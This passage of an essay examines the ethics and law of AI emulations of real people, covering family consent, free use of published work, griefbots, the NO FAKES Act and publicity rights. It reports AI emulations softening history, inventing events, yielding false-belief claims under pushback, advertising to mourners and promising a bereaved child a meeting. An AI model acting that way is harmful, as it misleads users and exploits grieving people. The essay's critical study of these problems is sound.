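On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that the company had paused depictions of King while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged a strong free-speech interest in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used. Representatives of other dead people could also ask for the same treatment. Because the company gave way, no court ruled on the dispute.

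Here the family used its authority to refuse, which is much easier to defend than using it to permit. Someone can agree that the monkey noises had to be removed without accepting that King's heirs could license an emulation of him to comment on next year's election. The remedy also depended on relatives noticing the videos and having a company's attention. Joan's daughter would have had no reason to look and less chance of a reply.

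### How much a family's agreement counts with the public

De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) describes an experiment in which the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki measured separately how much people care about the subject's wishes and the parents' wishes. In August 2023, 222 American adults read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from the texts, audio and images she left, but they don't know what she would have wanted. Participants rated how socially acceptable this would be, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable), then rated it again assuming Catherine's parents had agreed. Later, Iwasaki told a random half of them that Catherine had agreed while alive and the other half that she had opposed it, and asked for a final rating.

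| What participants knew | Acceptable (4–5) | Neutral (3) | Unacceptable (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes unknown | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Wishes unknown, parents agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Catherine had refused | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Catherine's agreement, compared with her refusal, raised ratings by 2.1 points on the five-point scale. Her parents' agreement raised the average by about 0.6, from 1.8 to 2.4, but the comparison was with their silence, not a refusal, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Iwasaki also told every group Catherine's wishes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of her yes from that of her no. Even so, most participants accepted the plan when Catherine had agreed, and most rejected it when only her parents had.

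The scenario doesn't quite fit the family view because Catherine's friends would be using the emulation, with her parents' approval. People might judge parents who wanted one for themselves less harshly. "Virtual android" also suggests something more elaborate than a chatbot. The survey predates much of the current market, so attitudes may have changed.

In Catherine's place, 59% of participants said they would have refused and 28% said they would have agreed. When they imagined being her parents, only 17% said they would have let her friends go ahead. This is some evidence against the worry that relatives will be too eager to agree, although people who imagine a bereavement may choose differently from people who are actually bereaved.

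Iwasaki tentatively concludes that the law should prohibit emulations of the dead unless the subject opted in. Recording a wish takes effort, so people who would gain or lose less from being emulated than that effort is worth won't record one, and the default decides for them. An opt-out rule allows emulations of all these people, including those who would mildly dislike it, while an opt-in rule allows none. If most people are opposed to being emulated, an opt-in rule also saves effort, because fewer people have to record a wish.

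This result reverses if families gain enough from emulating people who left no instructions, because the opt-out rule then does more good overall. Iwasaki considers such large gains unlikely where the subject would object, because relatives tend to share the subject's feelings and because those who wanted an emulation badly enough could pay the subject to agree. But they can pay only while the subject is alive, and the Olivers wanted their emulation very much. The argument for opting in therefore depends on the assumption that families gain little, which the survey didn't test.

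As a compromise, some legal scholars propose that probate courts presume relatives may use a dead person's data for memorials and education, unless there is evidence against it, and require the person's explicit consent for anything else. This rule would let Joan's daughter have an emulation of Joan but keep Joan out of insurance advertisements. It would be harder to apply to the Oliver interview, which was both a memorial and a piece of campaigning.

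### When relatives disagree or profit

"The family" is often several people who remember someone differently. If Joan's daughter wants an emulation and Joan's son can't bear the idea, the rules for funerals offer little help, because a funeral has to happen within days or weeks and someone must make the final decision. An emulation can wait, so a veto does less harm. But if every relative had a veto, an estranged cousin would have as much power as one of Joan's children. A sensible arrangement might let the daughter keep a private emulation based on her own letters and memories, but require her brother's agreement before anyone else could use it.

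Disagreements between relatives are also harder to express through an emulation. Two siblings who remember their brother differently can each read a statement, and a judge can compare the statements. A court shown two emulations of Christopher Pelkey, one forgiving and one not, would learn only that his relatives disagreed.

An estate can settle such disputes by majority, but the result may not look much like the subject's permission. King's sons Martin and Dexter outvoted their sister Bernice, two to one, to sell his Nobel medal and the Bible he had travelled with. In 2014 the estate, which the brothers controlled, sued her for both items, and the parties settled in 2016. Two heirs could use the same procedure to license an emulation that the third considered a betrayal.

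Money makes this worse, because it gives heirs a reason to say yes when the subject would have said no. In 2018, the company that licenses Martin Luther King Jr.'s words approved the use of one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks. Viewers soon pointed out that King had warned in the same sermon against advertisers and the urge to buy impressive cars. They could do so because the sermon was real and its full text was available. An emulated King could praise the truck in new sentences that viewers could not check against an original sermon.

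Heirs can profit from a decision and still make it responsibly. Royalties support widows and archives, and an heir with a valuable name to protect may guard it carefully. But the argument that relatives know the person best holds only if they are trying to answer as the person would. When a fee depends on the answer, someone who won't receive it ought to have a say, or the estate should need the subject's own prior consent.

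### Refusals and advance directives

Suppose Joan had told her daughter, "Don't ever make one of those of me." Her daughter would still grieve and would still know her mother better than anyone, but she could no longer claim to speak for Joan in giving permission, because she would know that Joan had refused. She could still argue that her own needs outweigh her mother's wishes. Whether the dead can be wronged at all is a separate question.

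An emulation made against Joan's wishes would give her family only new text in her name, and hardly any of Iwasaki's participants would have accepted such an emulation. People are sometimes thanked for overruling the dead, as Max Brod was for publishing the manuscripts his friend Franz Kafka had asked him to burn, but Brod gave readers novels that Kafka had written.

The family view can allow for this by treating relatives' authority as a default that an advance directive overrides. An advance directive is a document in which someone records, while still able to decide, what others may do later. Joan could refuse any emulation, allow one for her daughter but not for the public, or require her sister's approval for each new use. She could also set an end date, which would help because it is hard to write rules in 2026 for the technology of 2046.

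Iwasaki told De Gruyter that the legal effect of such a document is uncertain and varies by jurisdiction, but that it at least tells the family clearly what the person wanted. *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025) describes a "digital right to be dead" that the law has yet to recognise as important. Joan's directive would also be hard to enforce. The person most tempted to ignore it is her daughter, who holds the letters and may also be her executor, and she could make an emulation at home without anyone else knowing. Joan would be safer leaving the letters, with conditions, to her sister or an archive than relying on a sentence in her will.

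The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights to his name and likeness to a charitable foundation and restricted the use of his image for twenty-five years after his death. This restrained the people who inherited from him, but it didn't stop strangers from using his films and interviews to imitate him without the foundation's help. In October 2025, his daughter Zelda publicly asked strangers to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

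## The view that published words may be emulated without permission

Strangers who imitate Robin Williams work from films and interviews that anyone can watch. Some people conclude that anybody may build an emulation from what a person has published, and that neither the person nor their heirs have a right to veto it.

The view covers only published material, so it doesn't permit anyone to use Joan Pritchard's letters to her sister. But suppose Joan had also published a short history of her town's mills. Anyone may summarise the book, criticise it or teach from it, and holders of this view see no reason to treat a chatbot that answers as Joan the author any differently.

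### The case for free use

Copyright covers the particular sentences in Joan's book, but not her opinion that the mill owners were worse than they admitted or her habit of ending a chapter on a joke. Writers learn by copying each other's manner, and if every author owned theirs, later writers would have little left to use.

People have also invented speech for real people for as long as they have written history. Thucydides admitted that he composed speeches for his generals and politicians, giving them what the occasion seemed to call for. Hilary Mantel wrote three novels from Thomas Cromwell's point of view. A philosophy teacher does something similar on a small scale when she answers an objection as Hume would have, and nobody expects her to ask his heirs for permission. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, applies the same principle in its *NO FAKES One Pager* to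 pictures of people in news, commentary and art, which it says do not require "payment or even permission".

Giving people or their heirs a veto over emulation would do the most damage when the person emulated has something to hide. With a veto, Henry Ford's heirs could refuse any emulation of him that mentioned the anti-Jewish articles he published. The writing-software company Grammarly has also used the argument, defending itself on the ground that it drew on public work.

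People who hold this view accept some limits. Ramsey (2024) told a Senate committee that the First Amendment already allows the government to ban fraudulent uses of someone's identity and misleading commercial ones, but objected that the proposed replica laws reach further. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act* (2024), which library and technology groups also signed, goes further, claiming that a person's voice and appearance are facts, which the Constitution doesn't let Congress turn into intellectual property. Even if that is right, it restricts only Congress, and many states already recognise a right of publicity.

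### Objections to the NO FAKES Act

Most of the recent argument concerns the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give everyone a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. In July 2025, CDT (2025), a civil-liberties group, and eight others, including EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee. They objected that the bill's definition of a replica did not exclude satire or parody, and that the bill required people demanding removals to act in good faith but not reasonably. Anyone who disliked a video could then get it removed by complaining, which lawyers call a heckler's veto. Their example was an AI video that Donald Trump posted during the 2024 campaign, in which Kamala Harris appears to address an arena in front of a hammer and sickle. The groups conceded that reasonable people might disagree about whether the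 bill covered the video, but they worried that a platform would remove it without considering the question.

By June 2026, when the committee approved a revised version, the debate had shifted to the size of the penalties. NetChoice, a technology trade group, pointed out that a platform could owe up to $750,000 per work for failing to meet its removal duties, against $25,000 if it had complied in good faith. EFF, which signed another joint letter with the ACLU that month, warned that any platform that "guesses wrong" about satire faces the larger penalty. That seems overstated, since an honest mistake should bring the smaller one. But even a $25,000 penalty gives platforms a reason to delete satire when in doubt, because deleting it costs them almost nothing.

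There is some evidence that platforms would remove too much. Cato Institute (2026) cites studies of the existing copyright takedown system that put the share of false or improper requests anywhere from 5% to 70%. These estimates show that abuse happens, but they vary too widely to give much indication of how common it would be under a new law. TikTok and YouTube support the bill, according to Mollenkamp's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, so the largest platforms presumably think they can operate under it. Smaller ones may not be able to. The Library Copyright Alliance (2025) described a public library that closes its community website because it can't afford the filters.

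The sponsors have addressed part of this objection. The 2026 version has exceptions for nonprofit libraries and educational institutions, which weakens the best-known example against the bill. FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, written about the 2025 version, describes a hypothetical fourth-grade teacher who owes thousands of dollars for showing her class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. People can now also contest a removal, but few would do so for a parody because, as Cato notes, they must sign the challenge before a notary and the platform may still decline to restore the video.

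These objections give the free-use view limited support. EFF describes the bill as creating a property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style", but the right covers only voice and visual likeness, so a text-only chatbot based on Joan's book would fall outside it. The groups are also arguing about what the government may punish, so someone could agree with the ACLU's entire letter and still think it wrong to build an emulation of Joan without asking her.

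### Historical figures in the classroom

Teaching should be the easiest case for free use, because its purpose is respectable and most of the people emulated are long dead. *Voices from the Past* (Du, 2025) describes a system at Lingnan University in Hong Kong that let students question emulations of Mao Zedong, the writer Lu Xun, the revolutionary Qiu Jin and others. For each reply, the system retrieved passages from the figure's writings and related documents and displayed them alongside. Students noticed that Lu Xun blamed China's weakness on its culture, while Sun Yat-sen blamed it on politics. They could also ask questions that a good teacher can answer but a textbook can't, such as what Qiu Jin, whom the Qing government executed in 1907, would have thought of the 1911 revolution.

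There is little evidence that pupils learn more by talking to emulations of historical figures. In *Conversations for Learning*, Shanghvi, Thakare and colleagues had 52 Indian schoolchildren talk to emulations of Gandhi, Einstein, Benjamin Franklin and others. The questions moved from facts, such as which books Franklin wrote, towards ethics, such as what he thought about slavery. But the published analysis covers only one child and has no comparison class. EdSurge's *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024) reports that some teachers worry pupils will spend less time with original sources.

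A larger problem is that emulations have often been much nicer than the people they emulate. In January 2023, an app called Historical Figures offered conversations with 20,000 emulated people. Zane Cooper, a doctoral student, asked its Henry Ford about antisemitism. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023) reports that the emulation denied hating Jewish people and said it deeply regretted the antisemitic articles Ford had published. Futurism found that the app portrayed Andrew Jackson as a champion of racial equality, although the real Jackson owned almost a hundred slaves. The app also invented events when prompted. When Cooper asked its Fred Trump about playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy, it described the game as if it had happened.

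That app ran on GPT-3, and models have improved enormously since, but the same softening appeared two years later in a product for schools. When the historian Henrik Schönemann asked SchoolAI's Anne Frank who was responsible for her death, it suggested that "instead of focusing on blame" they remember the importance of learning from the past. Wilkins's *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* reports that Schönemann called the emulation "a kind of grave-robbing". SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) attributes the softening to the company's own instructions, which told the system to keep answers short, stay in character and stick to the lesson's theme. When asked who killed her, the emulation had replied that she died of illness in a concentration camp and changed the subject. SchoolAI then had the system step out of character when necessary, so the answer now names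 Bergen-Belsen and a bracketed note names the Nazis.

Instructions are probably only part of the cause. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 fictional characters and scored how well each stayed in role. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but decent characters and selfish ones, so the models had trouble even with characters much less evil than Himmler. Results for fictional villains may not hold for historical ones, and a language model did the scoring, but the result fits what Cooper found. Models also soften history when they aren't playing anyone. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) found that when models answered neutral questions, they rarely made up events and much more often left out the worst facts or used euphemisms, such as "population displacement" for a genocide.

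This is a problem for the free-use view. The best reason for denying Ford's heirs a veto was that they might insist on a flattering portrayal of him, but the app produced one without their involvement.

Builders can try to fix this by restricting the emulation to checked sources. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes what happened when the National Gallery of Denmark did this for the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen. The emulation couldn't say what she loved or hated, or what she thought of her contemporaries, and a critic compared its answers unfavourably with those of an over-prepared chief executive. The museum eventually printed cards with questions the emulation could answer.

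### The comparison with a biographer

Reviewers of a Ford biography can all read and criticise the same page, whereas an emulation portrays Ford differently to each user, who helps shape the portrayal. One of Du's students suspected that asking an emulated Mao about "capitalist roaders", Mao's term for party members who favoured capitalism, had pushed the answers towards his most extreme period. Several students admitted that they accepted answers they expected and scrutinised only the ones that surprised them.

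Users can also talk an emulation out of its subject's beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned a model to play historical characters, including Darwin. They started the model off with a claim that the character would have believed but is now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. Then they asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. The model stood by the claim only 14% of the time. A more intensive training method raised this to 62%, so builders can reduce the problem. But a pupil who argues with a Darwin trained by the simpler method will usually get it to back down, and may conclude that the real Darwin was easily persuaded.

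Conversation alone doesn't invalidate the comparison. An actor at a living-history museum answers questions all day as a Victorian mill owner, and nobody objects. But the actor knows roughly where the evidence ends and can break character to say so.

The bigger difference is that nobody reads an emulation's sentences before they go out. A biographer who invents a quotation has done something wrong, and the publisher can correct it in the next edition. The builder of an emulation chooses the sources and instructions, but the model writes the sentences. Satirists who improvise at least hear what they say. *We Asked an Obama Chatbot About the President's Education Record* (Klein, 2023) found that an emulation of Barack Obama was badly wrong about his policies. Klein noticed the errors because she had covered education politics as a reporter, but most users would have missed them.

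An emulation's competition with its subject matters mainly when the subject is still working. A biography of a novelist usually sends readers to the novels, whereas an emulation of the novelist can write another one. Experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues showed that fine-tuning has made good imitations cheap. Holders of the free-use view can reply, correctly, that pastiche has always been legal and that authors have always had imitators. But no earlier imitator could produce a book overnight for the price of a dinner, and it is hard to believe that the old tolerance would have developed if they could.

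Requiring permission would not remove this competition, just as it would not protect voice actors from authorised replicas. The coalition that R Street joined warned that studios would invest in licensed replicas of dead stars, and that living performers would also lose out to these. Some people who would gain rights under the bill also oppose it. Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) raises concerns on behalf of writers and documentary makers.

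### How much a label can fix

A clear label is the usual answer to false attribution, in which people take an emulation's words for the subject's own. Labels work well against the most basic form of this mistake, since a listener who knows that an AI wrote Harris's speech won't think she gave it. They may prevent false attribution better than permission would. The coalition noted that the 2024 bill let a licensed replica make statements the person never made, without telling the audience.

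Few users of a history app believe that they are talking to Henry Ford, but they may believe that Ford would have said something like what they read. A general label does not correct that belief. The Historical Figures app opened every conversation with a warning that it might not be accurate, while its App Store page promised the feeling of "really talking to these historical figures". Saying that an AI wrote the answer may even make people trust it too much. *If These Walls Could Talk* cites a study in which people relied too heavily on financial advice because they knew an AI had produced it.

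The paper proposes that museums instead present such emulations openly as fictional characters. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025), a study of a museum installation, similarly suggests that conversations about feelings and personal stories would signal an element of fiction. Presenting emulations as fiction is honest, and it would suit the Dalí emulation that visitors to his Florida museum call on a lobster-shaped telephone. It suits a history lesson less well, because a fictional Ford can't tell pupils what the real one thought.

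Labels on individual answers are more useful. The Lingnan system shows students which documents it retrieved, so they can see whether Sun Yat-sen's reply is based on a speech or on very little. If every answer also labelled which parts came from the record and which the model had guessed, users could tell where to distrust content that their own question had prompted. This would partly make up for the author's absence, but someone still has to read the sources, and a screenshot of one striking sentence will probably omit the labels.

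Labeling an imitation doesn't protect the author from competition. Learning that a machine wrote it won't deter a reader who wants a cheap thriller in a particular author's style, and a label that names the author advertises the imitation.

### Private, scholarly and paid emulations

The free-use view is most convincing for private emulations. Joan's former pupil, who argues with an emulation of her about the Corn Laws in the evenings, is doing something close to arguing with a book. He is the only person it could mislead, and he knows what it is because he built it. FIRE notes that even the NO FAKES Act would ban only public use or distribution. Joan might still dislike the emulation, and people who think she should control any use of her identity will say that her dislike is reason enough to stop him. That reason seems too weak when he is using only what she published.

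Scholarly use can be defensible even when it is public, because scholars expect to check the answers. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a chatbot for civil rights archives, expects history instructors to have students test its replies against the documents and published scholarship, and to reject it as the main interpreter of either. Du thinks such tools may suit professional historians and advanced graduate students better than beginners, although companies have sold them as better suited to beginners. Researchers often don't need to emulate a named person. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can answer as, for example, an unnamed American fashion writer in the 1870s, so the results can't damage a named person's reputation.

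Paid public emulations are the hardest to defend. Charging money isn't wrong in itself, since publishers sell biographies and comedians sell tickets. American courts look partly at how far a work transforms the person's likeness. But payment changes what the builder wants. The Historical Figures app was free to download but kept Hitler behind a paywall, presumably because people would pay to talk to him. If the subject is alive, the builder is also selling something the subject could have sold. A museum that charged visitors a few pounds to question a carefully sourced emulation of Joan Pritchard about the mills would do her little harm, even if she had never agreed to it. But a company that sold history lessons from "Joan Pritchard" while she was trying to earn a living as a tutor ought to have asked her first.

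## The view that some emulations are wrong even with permission

Some critics could still object to an emulation of Joan Pritchard even if she had tried it out and signed a careful consent form. Her permission covers what other people do in her name. It doesn't make the emulation safe for her grieving daughter, give it the right to reveal her sister's secrets, or turn a copy into someone who is actually there. These objections are separate, and an emulation may be open to one without the others.

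### Dependence and grief

Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, argues that griefbots could leave mourners worse off by making it easier to postpone grief. In ordinary grief, the relationship gradually becomes an inner sense of the dead person that the mourner can't easily lose. A griefbot keeps part of that relationship in a product. If Joan's daughter opens the app whenever she misses her mother most, she gets relief each time but has less reason to get used to life without her. She may then find it hard to stop, because switching the emulation off would feel like losing Joan again.

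A dependent customer is also easy to exploit. The company can raise its fee, or have the emulation of a grandmother recommend a T-shirt to a granddaughter who trusts her taste. Lindemann imagines the same influence affecting how someone votes.

*A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) goes further, arguing that there is something "inherently morally wrong" in the idea of a griefbot because its function is likely to disrupt grief. This conclusion depends on the "Freudian view" that mourners recover by detaching themselves from the dead. On a rival view, an ongoing bond with the dead, through photographs, graves or imagined conversations, is a normal part of grief. Lindemann accepts such bonds and objects only to one that depends on a machine. Both arguments rely on predictions about how griefbots affect mourners, and Lindemann acknowledges that there was no empirical evidence on this.

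### Three imagined services

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes three hypothetical services that companies could already have built and sold legally, and what might go wrong with each.

Bianca uploads messages from her late grandmother, Laura, to the app MaNana and chooses the free version, which carries advertisements. While Bianca is making carbonara from Laura's recipe, the emulation suggests ordering it from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected Laura and wants to say goodbye properly, but the app lets her delete only her account, not the emulation. Laura never gave permission, so a strict consent rule would have prevented this case.

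Consent would not have prevented the harm in the other two cases. Paren't is a service for children who have lost a parent. Anna, who is dying, spends months training an emulation of herself for her eight-year-old son, Sam, with her husband's full agreement. After the funeral, Sam refers to his mother in the past tense and the emulation corrects him. Later it says they will soon meet in person. Sam is left confused, even though both parents had agreed to everything.

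While in palliative care, a man called Henry secretly uses Stay to prepare an emulation of himself and pays for twenty years in advance. His son, Simon, doesn't want to use it and gets a stream of reminders, including emails from the emulation. His daughter, Rebecca, finds it comforting at first and then exhausting. When she asks the company to switch it off, the company refuses because its contract is with Henry.

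Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska mainly recommend mutual consent, meaning that both the subject and the people meant to talk to an emulation should agree before it contacts them. They also want emulations to stay on dedicated platforms and send no notifications elsewhere. Builders should retire an emulation respectfully when the person who supplied the data asks, or after a long period without use. They should also explain the risks before the first conversation, much as broadcasters warn people with epilepsy about flashing images. These rules would prevent nearly all the problems on Stay, but they would help Bianca less because they don't ban advertising.

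They recommend an age limit for children. The psychologist Sherry Turkle found that children treat interactive toys as "alive enough" to befriend, and other research suggests that even very young children think the mind can outlive the body. A warning about the nature of conversational AI is unlikely to help an eight-year-old who already half believes his mother is somewhere else. The age limit would override Anna's wishes, but she could still leave Sam letters and recordings, which can't generate a promise to visit him.

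### What mourners report

Research on actual users began on a small scale, with interviews that Anna Xygkou and colleagues published in 2023. They spoke to ten mourners who had used chatbots, some to simulate the dead and others to have a listener or a friend. The two services most often used to simulate the dead were Project December and Replika, according to *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Replika is a companion app created by Eugenia Kuyda, who had earlier built the chatbot of Roman Mazurenko. Interviews with ten people can show how mourners use such software but not how often it helps, and the models have changed a great deal since.

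For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to an emulation for between one month and two years. Most said it brought them relief. One woman felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and the emulation seemed to forgive her. "I know it is not real," she said, "but it made me feel so better." Another called her emulation a crutch. Many knew they might come to rely on it too much, and the software's mistakes tended to remind them that they were talking to an emulation.

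The same interviews give the critics some support. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's sternness because she didn't want him to be like that. Another showed an old photograph to the emulation of her grandmother, which replied with a detailed memory of a windy day and a scarf. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the day or the software had made it up.

Li and Lan recruited on social media, where people discuss digital mourning, and they note that this may have attracted people who already liked the technology. They also required at least a month's use, which excluded anyone who found a griefbot upsetting and stopped within a week. Half of the participants were mourning a grandparent. Only one had lost a partner, and none had lost a child.

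Bad experiences do turn up elsewhere. Hatherley and colleagues mention Christi Angel, a practising Christian, whose emulation of her dead partner told her that he was "in hell". *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) quotes users of the chatbot service Character.AI who disagree sharply. One compared talking to the dead through a chatbot with talking at a grave, another urged a mourner to be careful, and a third called an emulation of a dead child "nasty as hell". In interviews for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, people weighed comfort against dependence and prolonged grief, but they were describing what they expected griefbots to do rather than effects they had experienced.

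None of these studies compares mourners who used a griefbot with similar mourners who didn't. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) comes closest. Its quasi-experiments use social media data to compare people who took up a technology with people who didn't, without random assignment. But it covers companion chatbots in general, most of which don't emulate a dead person. Undark's *Do 'Griefbots' Help Mourners Deal With Loss?* (2024) criticized the lack of evidence of benefit. Two years later, Hatherley and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether griefbots help, harm or make no difference. There appears to be no controlled trial of their effect on grief.

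### Griefbots as medical devices

Lindemann proposes regulating griefbots as medical devices. A builder would have to show in trials that its griefbot does no harm and helps people with prolonged grief disorder, which is grief severe enough to disrupt daily life for many months. Only people with that diagnosis could then use it, under psychological or psychiatric supervision. Their conversations would count as patient data, which would rule out the T-shirt advertisement, and regulators could forbid builders from changing the subject's personality to keep users talking.

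Under this rule, Joan's daughter couldn't talk to the emulation in the first six months after the death, whatever she and Joan had agreed. The two main diagnostic manuals require symptoms to last at least six or twelve months, depending on which is used. If she grieved normally, she could never use the emulation.

The proposal also offers little evidence that griefbots would help the people it would still allow to use them. Lindemann's example is a Korean mother, Jang Ji-sung, who met a virtual version of her dead seven-year-old daughter for a television documentary and felt that she could finally say goodbye. That was one scripted meeting, and Lindemann notes how different it is from a chatbot someone can talk to every night.

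Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska find the proposal too narrow and too restrictive because it covers only griefbots meant to help with grief. Bianca had lost her grandmother seven years earlier and simply missed her. A bigger practical problem is that many people don't use products sold as griefbots. Of the 26 people Li and Lan interviewed, 17 had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance. A regulator could hardly treat Doubao as a medical device just because some users ask it to play their grandmother, so a medical-device rule would mostly burden companies that are open about selling griefbots. Rules for humanlike AI services in general, such as China's, might cover more of these conversations.

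Hatherley and colleagues more modestly suggest studying griefbots as tools that a therapist recommends and oversees. Grief therapists already use an exercise in which the patient speaks to an empty chair as if the dead person were sitting in it, then changes places and answers as that person. Studies have found that this reduces symptoms of complicated grief. If an emulation gave the answers instead, the patient would no longer draw on their own memories to answer, so the evidence for the empty chair doesn't apply to griefbots. Hatherley and colleagues agree that the difference needs testing, and they don't think current griefbots are ready for clinics.

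### Other people's secrets

Even a griefbot that helped Joan's daughter could wrong other people. Joan can't consent for her sister, or for the colleague and the pupils whose troubles appear in her letters. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's scheme has roles for the person whose data is used, the person who holds that data and the person who talks to the griefbot. The sister might hold some of the data, but the colleague and the pupils have no role, so mutual consent would not involve them.

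Users sometimes protect such people themselves. One woman told Li and Lan that she kept certain family matters from the AI, citing an old saying that family shame should not be spread. The precaution is sensible, but it depends on her guess about what her relatives would mind, and the company receives everything she includes.

A rule that everyone mentioned must agree would go too far, because it would forbid almost every emulation and, by the same principle, most memoirs. But a memoirist decides which secrets to print, whereas an emulation may reveal one to anyone who asks the right question. The objection is therefore strong against opening Joan's emulation to her former pupils and much weaker against private use by her daughter, who has already read the letters. Even in private use, a company that runs the emulation on its own computers gets a copy of secrets that nobody meant it to have.

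### Traits the subject never disclosed

A secret removed from the letters can still appear in the emulation's answers. A language model has learned from other people's writing which details tend to occur together, so it can infer a trait that the subject never mentioned. Suppose Joan never wrote about depression but did write about sleeping badly, cancelling visits, giving up the choir and dreading the start of term. Although each detail proves very little alone, the model could infer depression from the combination.

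Together, the four details can be strong evidence that Joan had depression. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of people like her have had depression, which is odds of 1 to 19, and that each detail is three times as common in the letters of those who have. If the details are independent, each one triples the odds, so all four raise them to 81 to 19, or a probability of 81%. Real details overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The model doesn't calculate this explicitly, but the details make some replies more likely. When the daughter asks why her mother stopped visiting in 1983, the emulation may answer that she was very low that winter.

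If the inference is right, the emulation has revealed something Joan chose to keep to herself. If it is wrong, which would happen about one time in five at 81% accuracy, her daughter has been told something false in her mother's voice. Joan might have agreed to the use of every letter without expecting either outcome.

Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues argue for this reason in *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) that consenting to the use of one's data is different from consenting to a model of one's mind. They describe an imaginary patient, Diego, whose clinic tests treatments on an emulation of him before choosing one. An insurer could later use the same emulation to estimate whether he will stick to his treatment. The emulation might also predict his behaviour correctly for the wrong reason, for example by attributing missed appointments to low motivation when Diego has trouble getting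 transport. They recommend separate permissions for collecting data, modelling the person, running simulations and sharing the results. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often emulations expose hidden traits.

Separate permissions would help Diego, but not someone who doesn't know the model exists. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of a person's mind that someone builds without that person's knowledge, perhaps from information other people supply. Joan's letters often reply to her sister's, so a builder could use them to model the sister as well. Joan's permission would then help create an emulation of her sister, who had not agreed to it.

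### When a copy takes the person's place

An accurate and discreet emulation may still be a poor substitute for a person. Danaher and Nyholm recognise this in their condition about authentic presence. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a team leader, Maya, who lets an emulation of her attend minor meetings. It accepts deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly, while her colleagues treat it as Maya. Her consent to the emulation does not help a colleague who needed her to object.

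Diego's case is worse because his clinic may stop listening to him. If he says that involving his family would be harmful and the emulation predicts otherwise, his therapist may treat his disagreement as a symptom. Diego could have agreed to the simulations and still wanted the clinic to believe him.

This objection is weaker for the dead. Joan is no longer alive, so an emulation of her doesn't take her place the way Maya's does, but it might take the place of living people. Lindemann worries that mourners will get used to a companion that is always patient and become disappointed with friends who aren't. Some of the people Li and Lan interviewed became uneasy when the emulation seemed likely to replace contact with the living, which suggests that at least some users notice the problem themselves. Sam could not be expected to notice it, and his father assumed the app was giving him the support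 he needed.

### The charge of paternalism

Hatherley and colleagues call it "infantilising" to assume that grieving people can't tell fiction from reality. They say most users engage in make-believe, much like an audience that joins in a play. Joshua Barbeau, who emulated his dead fiancée, said he knew it wasn't really her. Bereaved adults are also allowed to take antidepressants and consult mediums. If Joan wanted her daughter to have the emulation and her daughter finds it comforting, a regulator needs a good reason to forbid it.

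This is a good reply to the claim that griefbots deceive people, although someone who starts out pretending can come to partly believe it. Rebecca Nolan was building an emulation of her late father when she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her thought that if it worked she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well. The reply is weaker against the claim about dependence, because someone can know they are talking to software and still be unable to stop. It also doesn't justify making emulations for children, whom adults are supposed to protect, or exposing the sister's divorce.

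Users' reports of comfort can't settle the matter, because both sides expect them. Lindemann argues that relief after each conversation makes a griefbot hard to give up. Evidence of how users fare a year later would be much more useful. Researchers could randomly assign bereaved adults to an emulation, to a chatbot that listens without pretending to be anyone, or to ordinary support. They could then measure prolonged grief and contact with friends after a year or more, check participants' memories against letters and recordings, and see how people cope when the emulation is switched off.

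If people who used emulations in a trial did no worse than those who didn't, it would be hard to justify keeping griefbots from adults for their own good. If they felt better after each conversation but had more prolonged grief a year later, the critics would be right. If only people who already had prolonged grief disorder benefited, something close to the medical-device proposal would make sense. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve such a trial with eight-year-olds, so an age limit will probably have to rest on caution rather than trial evidence.

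## What American courts protect: a name, a voice or a whole identity

American courts have rarely addressed grief or dependence. If a company sells an emulation of someone without permission, that person would usually sue under the right of publicity, which many US states recognise and which lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. The right gives a living person something close to the veto over these features that the strict view of consent calls for. It does not extend to opinions or prose style, and supporters of free use would set roughly the same limit.

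Judges used to see these features together in the same case, because advertisers who wanted to use a celebrity usually wanted all of them. A company can now sell Joan Pritchard's name and voice separately, or sell a prediction of her judgement without either.

### What the subject has to prove

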